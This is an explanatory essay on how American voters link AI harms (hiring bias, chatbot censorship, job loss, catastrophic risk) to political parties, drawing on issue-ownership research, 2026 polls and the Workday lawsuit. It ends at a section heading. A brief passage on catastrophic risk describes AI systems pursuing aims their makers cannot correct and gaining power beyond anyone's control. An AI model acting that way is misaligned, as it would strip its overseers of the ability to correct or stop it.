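# Party labels on AI harms: bias, censorship, job loss and catastrophic risk

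## What it means for an AI harm to carry a party label

Americans tend to associate warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) with a political camp. To many listeners, someone who says that algorithms discriminate against Black job applicants sounds like a Democrat, and someone who says that chatbots censor conservative opinions sounds like a Republican. The complaint that machines will take people's jobs sounds populist because it sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and politicians on both the left and the right make it. The warning that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control is less clearly tied to any camp.

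A way of presenting an issue carries a party label when an audience associates it with one party or ideological camp, even if the speaker names no party. For example, a listener might hear the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" and guess that the speaker votes Democratic. People often make the same guesses. *What Goes with Red and Blue*, by the political scientist Alex Theodoridis and co-authors, asked respondents to guess the party or ideology of made-up candidates with randomly assigned issue priorities and biographical details. Voters who knew a good deal about politics and voters who knew little tended to agree on which issue positions go with which party, according to UC Merced's *Theodoridis Published in Political Behavior* (2019). They had more trouble with biographical details. This suggests that even people who know little about politics apply party labels, although concerns about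 AI may be too new to have labels as firm as those on older issues.

### Labels, gaps and polarization

A party label is a belief about which party's supporters worry about a harm, which may differ from who actually worries. The usual measure of actual worry is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. If 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want a certain law, the gap is 20 points. Polarization means that the parties' supporters or leaders move further apart over time. A gap that widens from 5 points to 20 in three years is polarization, while a gap that has stayed at 20 for a decade is a stable division.

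A concern could carry a strong party label even if Democrats and Republicans share it almost equally. For example, people might assume that only Democrats mind biased software when Republicans mind it nearly as much. The label would be a poor guide to public opinion, but it would still matter because people use partisan cues (information about where a party stands) to form their own views.

Issues also differ in the kind of disagreement they allow. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same outcome, such as peace or economic growth, and the parties compete over who can bring it about. A party with a lasting reputation for doing so has what political scientists call issue ownership. On a position issue, people want opposed outcomes, such as more or less redistribution of income. Donald Stokes drew this distinction in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), and thought that only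 evidence could settle which kind a given problem was. For example, *Strategic incentives, issue proximity and party support in Europe* (De Sio and Franklin, 2012) reports that the proposition that income and wealth should go more to ordinary people had overwhelming support in Slovenia but split Denmark roughly in half.

De Sio and Franklin therefore place valence and position issues at opposite ends of one scale, which runs from full agreement to an even split. They add that an issue on which everyone agrees may still involve a trade-off, and that parties will compete on it in valence terms only while the trade-off stays out of public debate. Hardly anyone wants hiring software that rejects good candidates because of their age, so this is a valence issue. But as soon as somebody asks what to do about the software, they face the position issue of whether the state should make employers report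 the race of every applicant.

### Harm, frame and policy

People arguing about AI often do not distinguish between the harm, the frame and the policy. The harm is what happens, for example when a qualified person does not get an interview. The frame is a way of presenting the harm that stresses one consideration, such as fairness, free speech or livelihoods. The policy is what somebody asks a government or company to do.

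In the standard account, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames typically do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, which treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because an audience that never hears of another cause or remedy is unlikely to think of one.

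A well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, isolates the effect. Subjects read that a disease would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. When the first program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, 22% did. Political frames are rarely equivalent in this way, because they usually emphasize different considerations. Mandatory testing for AIDS, for example, looks different as a civil liberties issue than as a public health issue. Frames also don't work on everyone. Entman notes that a person with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however strongly the question stressed public health.

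Parties that share a goal can also disagree about policy. Egan (2013), in *Consensus Issues*, examines goals that liberals and conservatives share and that neither party can oppose without losing support. The parties differ over which of these goals should come first, how well those in government have pursued them, and which policies would achieve them. Voters often like that a party prioritizes a goal but dislike its main proposals for achieving it. Abortion, gay rights and gun rights are exceptions, because on those issues the parties' positions themselves lose them votes. On a consensus issue, a party may accept that a harm is real but reject the policy meant to address it, so a "no" vote on an AI bill is weak evidence that the legislator thinks the problem is imaginary.

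*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses debates and votes to reconstruct a case from hiring in Illinois. In 2019 the state passed a law under which companies that use AI to review videos of job interviews must notify candidates and get their consent. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. A Republican representative called it a good "personal protection bill". Under an amendment considered two years later, businesses that let AI alone decide whom to invite to an in-person interview would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as a minimal burden. Other legislators objected to the burden on small businesses, and a small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted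 against it.

The possible harm, unfair treatment by hiring software, was much the same in both years, but the policy changed from notice to reporting. The framing of the debate also changed, from transparency and privacy in 2019 to racial bias in 2021. Because both changed together, we cannot tell from the votes which change lost Republican support, and Jacobson and colleagues use the case to discuss both. They also doubt that the parties agreed very deeply in 2019. Democrats may have accepted a weak law as a first step, and Republicans as a way to prevent a stronger one. One Democrat warned that notice alone might do little about discrimination while giving employers cover to keep using the software.

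### One rejection, four descriptions

A fuller example is a lawsuit now before a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithms caused his rejection from more than 100 jobs over seven years. According to court documents, he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. (Duffy, 2025, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday’s hiring tech prevented people over 40*).

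The harm itself is still in dispute. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims go forward, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. One of them is that the software can screen out people based on "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in an employment history. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the suit about age. After the June ruling, Workday asked the judge to disband that group and refuse a wider class action, and a hearing is due in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

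Suppose there is no doubt that an AI system assessed an application and the applicant received a rejection within the hour. People with different concerns could still describe that event in at least four ways.

| Frame | Problem | Culprit | Moral charge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The system turns away older, Black or disabled people more often than others who are equally able | A vendor that built its product on records of past prejudice, and the employers who bought it | Unequal treatment | Tests of rejection rates by group, reports to the state, lawsuits |
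| Suppression | The system marks down people whose record reveals the wrong opinions | Politically one-sided engineers and executives | Punishment for belief | A ban on scoring viewpoints, publication of the scoring rules |
| Displacement | Machines take over the recruiter's work, and later the work that the applicant wanted | Employers and investors who want to save on wages | Profit ahead of livelihoods | A human reader for every application, limits on automation, support for people out of work |
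| Loss of oversight | An institution hands decisions to a system that nobody can explain or correct | Developers who release such systems and managers who rely on them | Recklessness | Tests before release, a working means of shutting the system down, limits on what people may delegate |

Only the discrimination version matches Mobley's suit. It does not require anyone to have intended harm. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, and the case continued without them. Unlike the discrimination version, the suppression version depends on what the applicant believes. If the résumé listed a job with a conservative campaign group, the same rejection letter would become a story about censorship. In the displacement version, neither race nor opinion matters, and the applicant is on the same side as the recruiter who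 once read the applications.

When the complaint is about loss of human oversight, the timing of a rejection matters much more than who the applicant is. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, points to rejections that arrived within a few hours or in the middle of the night as a sign that no human had reviewed the applications, Duffy reported. Workday replies that its customers keep full control of hiring and that it designs its tools around human oversight. If true, that is a good answer to the charge that nobody is in control, but a weaker answer to the charge of discrimination, since a manager can approve a biased ranking without noticing the bias.

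All four descriptions could be true of the same software, and a remedy for one harm may not address the others. An employer who equalized rejection rates between old and young applicants could keep replacing its staff with machines. A rule that a person must read every application would please critics of automation but would bring back any prejudices that person has. The choice of frame therefore strongly affects which policy will seem natural, and therefore which groups and politicians are likely to take an interest.

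### The parties behind the labels

Democrats rely on Black voters, many Hispanic and Asian American voters, college graduates, city dwellers and less religious people, and their organized supporters include labor unions and civil rights organizations. Republicans rely on white voters without college degrees, evangelical Christians, people in rural areas and small towns, and many business owners. Both coalitions include people who could lose their jobs to automation.

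People who identify as Republicans are also far more aware of ideology, and more guided by it, than people who identify as Democrats, according to *Ideological Asymmetry of the American Party System*. This helps sustain their opposition to social welfare policies that are popular with the electorate and would benefit many of them. A Republican voter who fears automation may therefore still oppose a new government program for the workers it displaces, an example of Egan's split between goal and policy within one person.

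The labels come from American parties and American disputes. Because the United States has only two large parties, a concern associated with one easily looks foreign to the other. In a country with six or seven parties, the same concern might belong to a small party or to several at once. Concerns about AI bias also recall American disputes over civil rights law, and concerns about censorship recall disputes over social media moderation. A warning that sounds partisan in Ohio may sound like ordinary consumer protection in Denmark. Other issues also divide some countries more than others, as with redistribution, which divides Danes but hardly divides Slovenes.

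### Catastrophic risk and the question of spillover

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. For example, people might use AI to make a biological weapon, or AI systems might pursue aims that their makers cannot correct and gain too much power for anyone to stop them. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on forecasts and on the behavior of present systems, whereas Mobley can produce a time-stamped rejection.

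Preventing such a catastrophe is about as close to a pure valence issue as any in politics, because every party wants to avoid extinction. But legislators who agree on the danger can still disagree about licensing developers, requiring tests or slowing development, because these policies raise familiar questions about the size of government and the freedom of business.

Advocates who worry about catastrophe have an obvious reason to link it to harms that people can already see, which make a remote danger more concrete. If nobody can explain why a program rejected a job applicant, it is fair to ask who will be able to explain a far more powerful system. But that applicant already figures in an argument about discrimination, and could figure in others about censorship or jobs. Jacobson and colleagues observe that people can attach AI to many existing fields of policy, from policing to insurance,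 and they consider it unsettled how far AI will inherit the divisions of whichever field it becomes attached to. The laws they studied dealt with bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition, so they leave catastrophic risk untested, including whether it takes on the partisan division of a labelled harm when someone presents the two together.

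## Issue ownership, and whether either party owns AI

Voters tend to connect some issues with one party, such as health care with Democrats and crime with Republicans. If one party owned AI as an issue in this way, a warning about any AI harm would tend to sound as if it came from that party. Polls from 2026 suggest neither party owns it. But those polls mostly asked which party would handle AI better, while a party label depends on which party comes to mind.

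### Where the theory comes from

Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie gave an early account of issue ownership in *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (1983), which dealt mainly with Europe. In their view, parties seldom debate the same question directly. Each party stresses the issues on which it already has a good reputation and says little about the rest, a strategy known as selective emphasis. A socialist party might campaign on pensions while its conservative rival campaigns on taxes. The election result then depends partly on which issue dominates the campaign.

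In 1996, John Petrocik applied the idea to American presidential elections. He defined ownership as a reputation for handling a problem better than the other party, and traced it to voters' belief that the party is more sincere about the problem and more committed to solving it. He thought most voters have no particular solution in mind. They just want the problem fixed, and they trust the party with the strongest reputation to fix it. His theory therefore fits valence issues better than position issues.

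Later evidence is mixed. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere reviewed 35 studies from roughly the preceding decade, along with the wider literature, in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* (2015). Several studies confirm that parties favor the issues they own, but many others find that parties often campaign on their rivals' issues. Some researchers find that ownership affects votes directly, while others find an effect only when the voter considers the issue important.

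### Competence and association

Walgrave and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the definition, which combines two beliefs. Competence ownership means that voters think a party is best able to deal with an issue. Associative ownership means that voters spontaneously think of the party when they think of the issue, whether or not they expect it to perform well. For example, a voter might associate a green party with the climate but not want it to run climate policy. The two beliefs are only weakly correlated among survey respondents in Norway, Belgium and Switzerland. Walgrave and colleagues expect more overlap in a two-party system such as the American one.

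A party label is close to associative ownership. Someone who hears "algorithmic discrimination" and thinks of Democrats has not yet judged whether Democrats would reduce discrimination. But American pollsters nearly always ask about competence. The standard question, from the American National Election Studies, is which party people trust to do a better job of handling an issue.

The answers are hard to interpret. People who identify with a party tend to name it as the most competent on almost any issue, so a party's rating partly reflects its general popularity. Whether people agree with the party's policies also affects their answers. In an experiment described by Walgrave and colleagues, Andrew Therriault compared the standard question with one about which party is "better qualified" and another about which has "better ideas". The three versions gave related but different results, and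 the standard one was the most prone to partisan bias. In another study, researchers interviewed 20 people in depth about how they chose their answers. Many had considered how much the party cared about the issue and where it stood, although the question mentioned neither.

American surveys that measure association are rarer, but More in Common asked voters in the 2026 midterm elections what they thought each party's priorities were. According to The National Memo's *Poll* (2026), Republicans believed that LGBT and transgender policy was the Democrats' top priority, while independents ranked it fourth. Only 7% of Democrats called it one of their own top issues. The share of all voters who placed it among the Democrats' top three priorities fell from 34% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. Voters' association of a party with an issue can therefore be inaccurate, differ greatly between audiences, and weaken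 within two years.

### How parties gain and lose an issue

Parties promote the interests of the groups that support them, and voters learn over decades to expect this. These groups change slowly, and so do the reputations that come from them. A party's record in office can change opinion much faster. Petrocik argued that when a government performs badly on an issue such as the economy, its opponents gain a temporary advantage, which he called a lease. The lease ends when conditions improve or the new government also fails.

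Jane Green and Will Jennings develop this distinction in *The Politics of Competence* (2017). They separate a party's lasting reputation on an issue from short-term changes in how well people think it is performing. They also describe a general sense of competence, which raises or lowers a party's ratings on all issues together. A party that seems incompetent overall will do badly even on issues it has long owned. A single poll mixes all three, so researchers need a series of polls, or a comparison across issues, to identify ownership.

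Issue ownership might also influence how people judge conditions under the governing party. A party's reputation on crime, for example, could affect how safe people think the streets are while that party is in office. Performance would then be a weaker check on reputation than Petrocik's idea of a lease implies.

Parties can also try to gain ownership of an issue by talking about it. *The Limits of Issue Ownership Dynamics* describes two experiments, from election campaigns in 2007 and 2009, in a country with five main parties. The researchers first asked people how competent they thought the parties were on issues such as crime. Weeks later, they showed some participants a few minutes of a real evening news program with a fake item inserted, in which a real party leader calmly explained the party's position for 30 seconds. A control group watched the program without the item. The message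 raised the party's perceived competence among viewers who already liked the party, but had no effect on those who disliked it. The samples, 1,365 people in 2007 and 613 in 2009, did not represent the whole population, and one short clip is a much weaker influence than a campaign.

Associations are harder to change. Walgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which parties failed to take over issues that voters connected with a rival. Talking about such an issue can even help the rival, because it reminds voters of the connection. Only attention over many years seems to work. The Swiss People's Party became the party that Swiss voters associate with immigration as it grew from a small agrarian party into a large national-conservative one. AI is too new for any party to have built such a record.

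Egan's 2013 book *Partisan Priorities* compares the American parties' actions with their reputations. It finds that a party in power devotes more lawmaking and government spending to the issues it owns, but neither performs better on them nor holds more popular positions. Egan also finds that politicians tend to ignore the public's policy preferences on issues their party owns. Voters who trust the owner to fix the problem, as Petrocik describes, can therefore expect effort, but not necessarily a better result or a policy they like.

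If Egan is right, a party that owned AI would spend money and pass laws on it more consistently than the other party. Ownership would also carry a risk for people who worry about AI, because an owning party with firm views might neglect remedies that most voters want.

### What ownership can do in a polarized electorate

The benefits of ownership may be smaller than they were when Petrocik wrote. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022), in *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*, list the environment, health care, poverty and Social Security as Democratic issues, and crime, national defense and terrorism as Republican ones. In a survey experiment, they prompted people to think about the issues a party owns, then measured how they intended to vote. This changed the voting intentions of pure independents, who feel no attachment to either party, but not those of partisans.

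Wright and colleagues also quote a complaint by Goggin and Theodoridis that nearly all the survey evidence on ownership pools the whole electorate. Pooled figures can be misleading. Suppose that 45% of voters are Democrats, 45% are Republicans and 10% are pure independents, and that every partisan names their own party as better on health care. If the independents prefer Democrats by eight to two, Democrats lead on the issue by 53% to 47%, even though every Republican prefers their own party. A campaign about health care could decide a close election by swaying those independents. But Republicans would still have little reason to accept a Democrat's warnings about health care, and the same would presumably apply to AI.

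### Whom voters trust on AI

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans had a small lead, 42% to 40%, in a New York Times/Siena University poll earlier that month. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) notes that AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led.

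Three other polls used different answer options. A spring NBC News poll, which Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) summarizes, let voters say that neither party was better or that both were about the same. Nearly everyone in the April poll behind Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* picked a party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it.

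| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Net advantage | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February 27–March 3 | 19% | 20% | Republicans +1 | 49% |
| Fox News, April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | Democrats +5 | 53% |
| Times/Siena, September 8–13 | 40% | 42% | Republicans +2 | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | Democrats +2 | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 29 | 42% | 29% | Democrats +13 | 59% |

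The share of people who chose either party ranges from 39% in the NBC poll to 97% in the Fox poll, mostly because the polls offered different answer options. Among those who chose a party, the two are close to even in every poll except Quinnipiac's.

Most of the leads are too small to distinguish from a tie. A poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage, and the margin on a lead is wider. If D and R are the two parties' shares and n is the effective sample size, the margin on the lead is about 1.96 × √((D + R − (D − R)²) / n). AP-NORC's published margin of 2.9 points implies that its sample of 2,140 adults is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,140, which gives a margin of about 3.8 points on the Democrats' two-point lead. By the same method, the margin is about 3.9 points for NBC's one-point Republican lead and about 5.9 points for the Democrats' five-point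 lead in the Fox poll.

Quinnipiac's 13-point gap is too large to dismiss in this way. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from a survey of likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20, also describes a significant Democratic advantage. Timing might explain part of the difference between polls. The Times/Siena interviews ended the day before President Trump responded publicly to the growing anxiety about AI, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). But AP-NORC interviewed people later than Rasmussen did and found almost a tie, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. AP-NORC also surveyed all adults, while Quinnipiac surveyed registered voters, and some people who lean toward the Democrats may choose "neither" when it is offered. The published results do not show which of these factors matters most.

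Comparing AI with other issues helps separate ownership from general popularity. Democrats led on all seven issues in the Quinnipiac poll, by 24 points on health care but only 3 on immigration. Their lead averaged 11 points on the six issues other than AI, and voters preferred a Democratic House by 12. Their 13-point lead on AI is therefore about what one would expect from a party that was ahead on every issue polled. The parties' traditional reputations still show in the size of the leads, with Democrats strongest on health care.

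The same comparison gives a different result in the Times/Siena poll. Rothschild reports Democratic leads of 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living, 7 on immigration and 10 on the deficit, an average of 8. Republicans therefore did about 10 points better on AI than on those issues. This is the best evidence of a Republican advantage in any of the polls, but Quinnipiac's results point slightly the other way, and a real reputation should show up in both polls.

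Ownership should also last. The five polls cover about seven months, and parties can gain a lead on an issue quickly. In February 2026 American adults were about evenly split on which party would better handle the cost of living. By late September registered voters preferred the Democrats by 38% to 27% (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026, *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party*). Adults and registered voters are not quite the same group, but the change looks much more like one of Petrocik's leases than a reputation built over decades. Republicans went on to lose the midterms, when most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated with Trump (PBS News, 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*).

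Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each group said neither was, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is unusual, because partisans readily name their own party. One likely reason is that the parties have not made clear what they would do. Rothschild describes Trump as pushing for rapid expansion, other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as feeling urgency about AI but having no common plan. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs", according to Newsmax.

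Rothschild suggests that Republicans could make small gains if AI became more important to voters. Ownership theory gives them little reason for optimism, because their lead is only two points and Wright and colleagues' results suggest that raising the issue would move mainly pure independents. Infobae reported that less than 1% of voters in the Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Walgrave and colleagues suspect that people judge parties' competence on such minor issues largely by which party they already like.

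### AI and the older issues behind it

Even if neither party owns AI, a party may own the issue that a particular AI harm brings to mind. For example, the Times/Siena voters split almost evenly over which party to trust on AI, but much less evenly over building data centers, the large computing facilities on which AI runs. According to Infobae, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed construction. Democratic opponents cited environmental concerns almost twice as often as Republican opponents, who were more likely to say that they distrusted AI in general. The environment has long been a Democratic issue, but that has not prevented Democrats and Republicans from working together to stop data centers in dozens of states and municipalities.

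Concerns about biased algorithms belong to the older issue of civil rights. Petrocik's account of parties' social bases suggests that voters will connect this issue with Democrats because of the groups that support the party. Voters could therefore see AI bias as a Democratic issue before either party had done anything about AI. They could do so even if most of them doubted that Democrats would handle it well, since people can associate a party with an issue without trusting the party to handle it.

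Free speech is harder to assign to a party. Wright and colleagues do not list it among the owned issues, and it is not one of the seven issues in Quinnipiac's poll. Almost everyone favors free speech in the abstract, but people disagree about what a company may remove or refuse to say. On such contested issues, Walgrave and colleagues expect that the party people associate with the issue is more likely to differ from the party they consider most competent to handle it. Many people could associate complaints about chatbot censorship with Republicans without believing that Republicans have a good solution.

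Job loss is partly an economic issue, and the party with the advantage on the economy changes over time. Rothschild notes that the economy had favored Republicans in recent years, but by September 2026 Democrats led on it in both the Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls. If AI put many people out of work, voters might blame whichever party held the White House. The party label on job loss could then change after an election, which is much less likely for civil rights.

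Republicans have long had the stronger reputation on defense. That reputation could extend to arguments about military AI or competition with China, which Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call highly important. In 2026, however, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 8 points on international conflicts, and Rasmussen Reports had them ahead on national security. Catastrophic risk fits only partly within this issue. A warning that terrorists could use AI to build a biological weapon sounds like a matter of national security, but the risk of people losing control of AI doesn't clearly belong to any older issue already associated with a party.

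## How party cues change opinion

Even when neither party owns an issue, voters can take a side by learning where their own party stands. In research, these partisan cues often have a large effect on people's opinions, but the effect varies greatly between experiments. In some, people even move toward the other party's leader.

### How a leader's position reaches voters

The standard account comes from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller thought most people have no settled opinion on most issues. They have heard a mixture of arguments, some conflicting, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. Their answers change when the mixture changes.

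The process begins when politicians take positions and the news media report them. People who follow politics hear these messages and learn which ones come from their own side. They accept most of those and resist the others, so they gradually gather more arguments for their party's view than against it. People who pay little attention to politics miss most of the messages, and their opinions change less.

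If this account is right, the most attentive Democrats and Republicans should be the most likely to share the leaders' view when the leaders of both parties agree, and the furthest apart when the leaders disagree. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Early in the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. After prominent liberals turned against the war, attentive liberals did too, while attentive conservatives mostly kept supporting it.

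A difficulty with such evidence is that voters might choose a party because they already agree with it. Gabriel Lenz addressed this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) with repeated surveys of the same people, before and after an issue became prominent. He found that many people who learned the candidates' positions during a campaign then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. He found little sign that people switched to the candidate who shared their view. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, George W. Bush proposed investing some Social Security money in the stock market and Al Gore opposed the idea. Voters who learned this tended to adopt their candidate's view.

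Neither party had a united position on AI in September 2026, so Zaller's theory would predict fairly small partisan gaps for now, and larger ones among attentive voters if party leaders take clear and opposite sides.

### How much a party's endorsement can do

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen tested how far people would follow their party against their own principles. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and told them the study was about memory. Each student read a realistic but invented newspaper report about a state welfare program. The generous version gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The stringent version gave $250 a month, partial insurance and few other benefits. No real program at the time was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second.

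Cohen also varied which party supported the program. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans were in favor, and the other half read the reverse. The students then rated the program from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

| Students and program | Average rating when Democrats were in favor | Average rating when Republicans were in favor |
|---|---|---|
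| Liberals, generous program | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, stringent program | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous program | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, stringent program | 3.00 | 4.86 |

The highest rating in the study came from conservatives who believed that Republicans supported the generous program. Students followed their party even though they had views of their own. In a second study, liberals who read nothing about the parties rated the generous program higher than the stringent one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Other liberals read about either a stringent program backed by Democrats or a generous one backed by Republicans, and they rated the stringent program higher, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as other students did.

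The students did not think they had followed their party. In the first study, they said their philosophy of government and the details of the program had influenced them most. They rated the influence of what the typical Democrat or Republican believes lowest, at 3.25 on a seven-point scale. Asking people whether party affects their views on AI would therefore be a poor way to measure its effect.

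Cohen's results probably exaggerate the effect of party cues in ordinary life. The samples were small, the students were unusually partisan, and the reports quoted politicians as well as giving the level of support. In a follow-up without the quotations, liberals who learned that Democrats opposed the generous program rated it 4.07, compared with 5.20 among those who read nothing about the parties. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the cue removed most of their enthusiasm but did not make them opponents.

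Larger studies also find that a policy's content affects opinion. In 2009 Adam Berinsky reported an experiment in which 4,019 American adults considered military intervention in South Korea. Changing the parties' positions from united opposition to united support raised support for intervention by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties changed support by 5% to 12%.

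How much an argument's content affects opinion may depend on how far apart the parties seem. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), with experiments on offshore oil drilling and legal status for young immigrants. They gave people arguments that earlier participants had rated as strong or weak. Some people also read which party supported each side. Of these, some read that the parties were far apart and internally united, and others read that they were closer together and internally mixed.

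Without a party cue, or when the parties seemed close, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties seemed polarized, people mostly sided with their own party, even if it had the weaker argument, and they were more confident in their opinions. If the same applies to AI, good evidence about a harm will persuade more people before the parties polarize over it than afterwards.

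### Following one's own leader and rejecting the other

Cohen's students learned both parties' positions at once, so a liberal who turned against a program could have been following Democrats or reacting against Republicans. Stephen Nicholson (2012) separated these two effects in *Polarizing Cues*. During the 2008 presidential campaign, he asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, two issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. One group read only a description of the policy. A second group also read that Obama supported it, and a third group read that McCain did.

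An endorsement from Obama or McCain did not increase support for a policy in the candidate's own party, but it made members of the other party more likely to oppose the policy, according to Nicholson's summary for the American Journal of Political Science (2014). In another experiment, President Bush's endorsement also drove away Democrats without attracting Republicans. Nicholson also tested party names alone, and these did not polarize opinion in the same way.

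Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found that people follow their own leader if the leader is Donald Trump. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, including abortion, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, so Barber and Pope could truthfully attribute either kind of position to him. They randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three survey groups. One answered questions that did not mention Trump, one learned of his liberal statements, and one learned of his conservative statements. For example, a question in the liberal group began by mentioning that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10.

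Many respondents moved toward whichever position they heard Trump held. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* lists those who moved most: strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. These conservatives became more likely to support a liberal policy when they heard that Trump supported it. The same study design would work for opinion on AI, since Trump has both dismissed AI risk and accepted the need for guardrails.

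Less knowledgeable people moved most in Barber and Pope's experiment, whereas Zaller expected attentive people to follow their leaders most closely. This is probably because outside an experiment, inattentive people rarely learn what a leader thinks about a specific policy. Barber and Pope told everyone the leader's position, and people who know little about politics have fewer arguments of their own to resist it with.

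Nicholson's results differ from Barber and Pope's on whether a leader can persuade supporters, plausibly because they studied different leaders. Some Republicans distrusted McCain, their nominee, particularly on immigration, while Trump had an unusually loyal following. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that parties can also persuade their voters. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland. Voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms that their preferred parties had started, although people usually dislike welfare cuts. This result is more convincing than answers about an invented program because the policies were real and had costs.

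### Sensible shortcut or loyalty

Political scientists explain these results in two main ways. The first is that people use party cues as a shortcut. Most people don't have time to study a bill on AI testing, but they know roughly what their party values, so its position is useful evidence about whether they would like the bill. The second explanation, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, is that people want to agree with their own side and disagree with the other, and they interpret the facts to fit.

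A voter can even have good reason to reject a policy because the other party supports it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would serve her values. She believes from experience that the rival party supports 30% of the bills that would serve her values and 80% of those that would not. When she hears that the party supports this bill, the chance falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. She can reach this conclusion without disliking the other party, because she is treating its endorsement as evidence. If she had read the bill first and was already 95% sure that it would serve her values, the same news would lower her confidence only to about 88%.

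If party cues are shortcuts, people should rely on them less when they have clear information about a policy. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which Ryan McKay and a colleague found that they did. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. This suggests that some people follow their party because they lack information, and that careful thought cannot replace that information.

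Cohen's results are harder to explain as students taking a shortcut, because they had detailed information and could remember it. In his third study, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading as carefully as those who did not (6.29 against 5.85 out of 7) and recalled about as many details. In a fourth study, the students' view of the policy itself changed, including what they assumed it would do and which moral values they thought were at stake. This looks like biased reasoning, although Cohen had also expected the party cue to change how many favorable and unfavorable thoughts people listed about each program, and in the third study it did not.

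Researchers can also separate the explanations by changing people's motives. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked some participants to form an accurate opinion of an energy law, and found that this affected how strongly partisanship shaped their reasoning. If people used party cues purely as a shortcut, the request should have made little difference, since they would already be trying to get the right answer. But four experiments on lobbying fit the shortcut view better. On average, respondents followed their party's position less after reading that special interests had influenced it, although one experiment departed from the pattern. Voters who only wanted to be loyal would have less reason to care where the position came from.

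The evidence does not support either explanation alone, and the mixture probably differs between people and issues. Cohen expected party influence to be strongest when the facts about a policy are ambiguous and the issue is relevant to the party. Most AI policies are ambiguous to most voters. A plain description of what an AI bill requires should reduce the partisan gap if voters mainly use party cues as shortcuts, but much less if they mainly follow them out of loyalty.

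### When people move toward the other party

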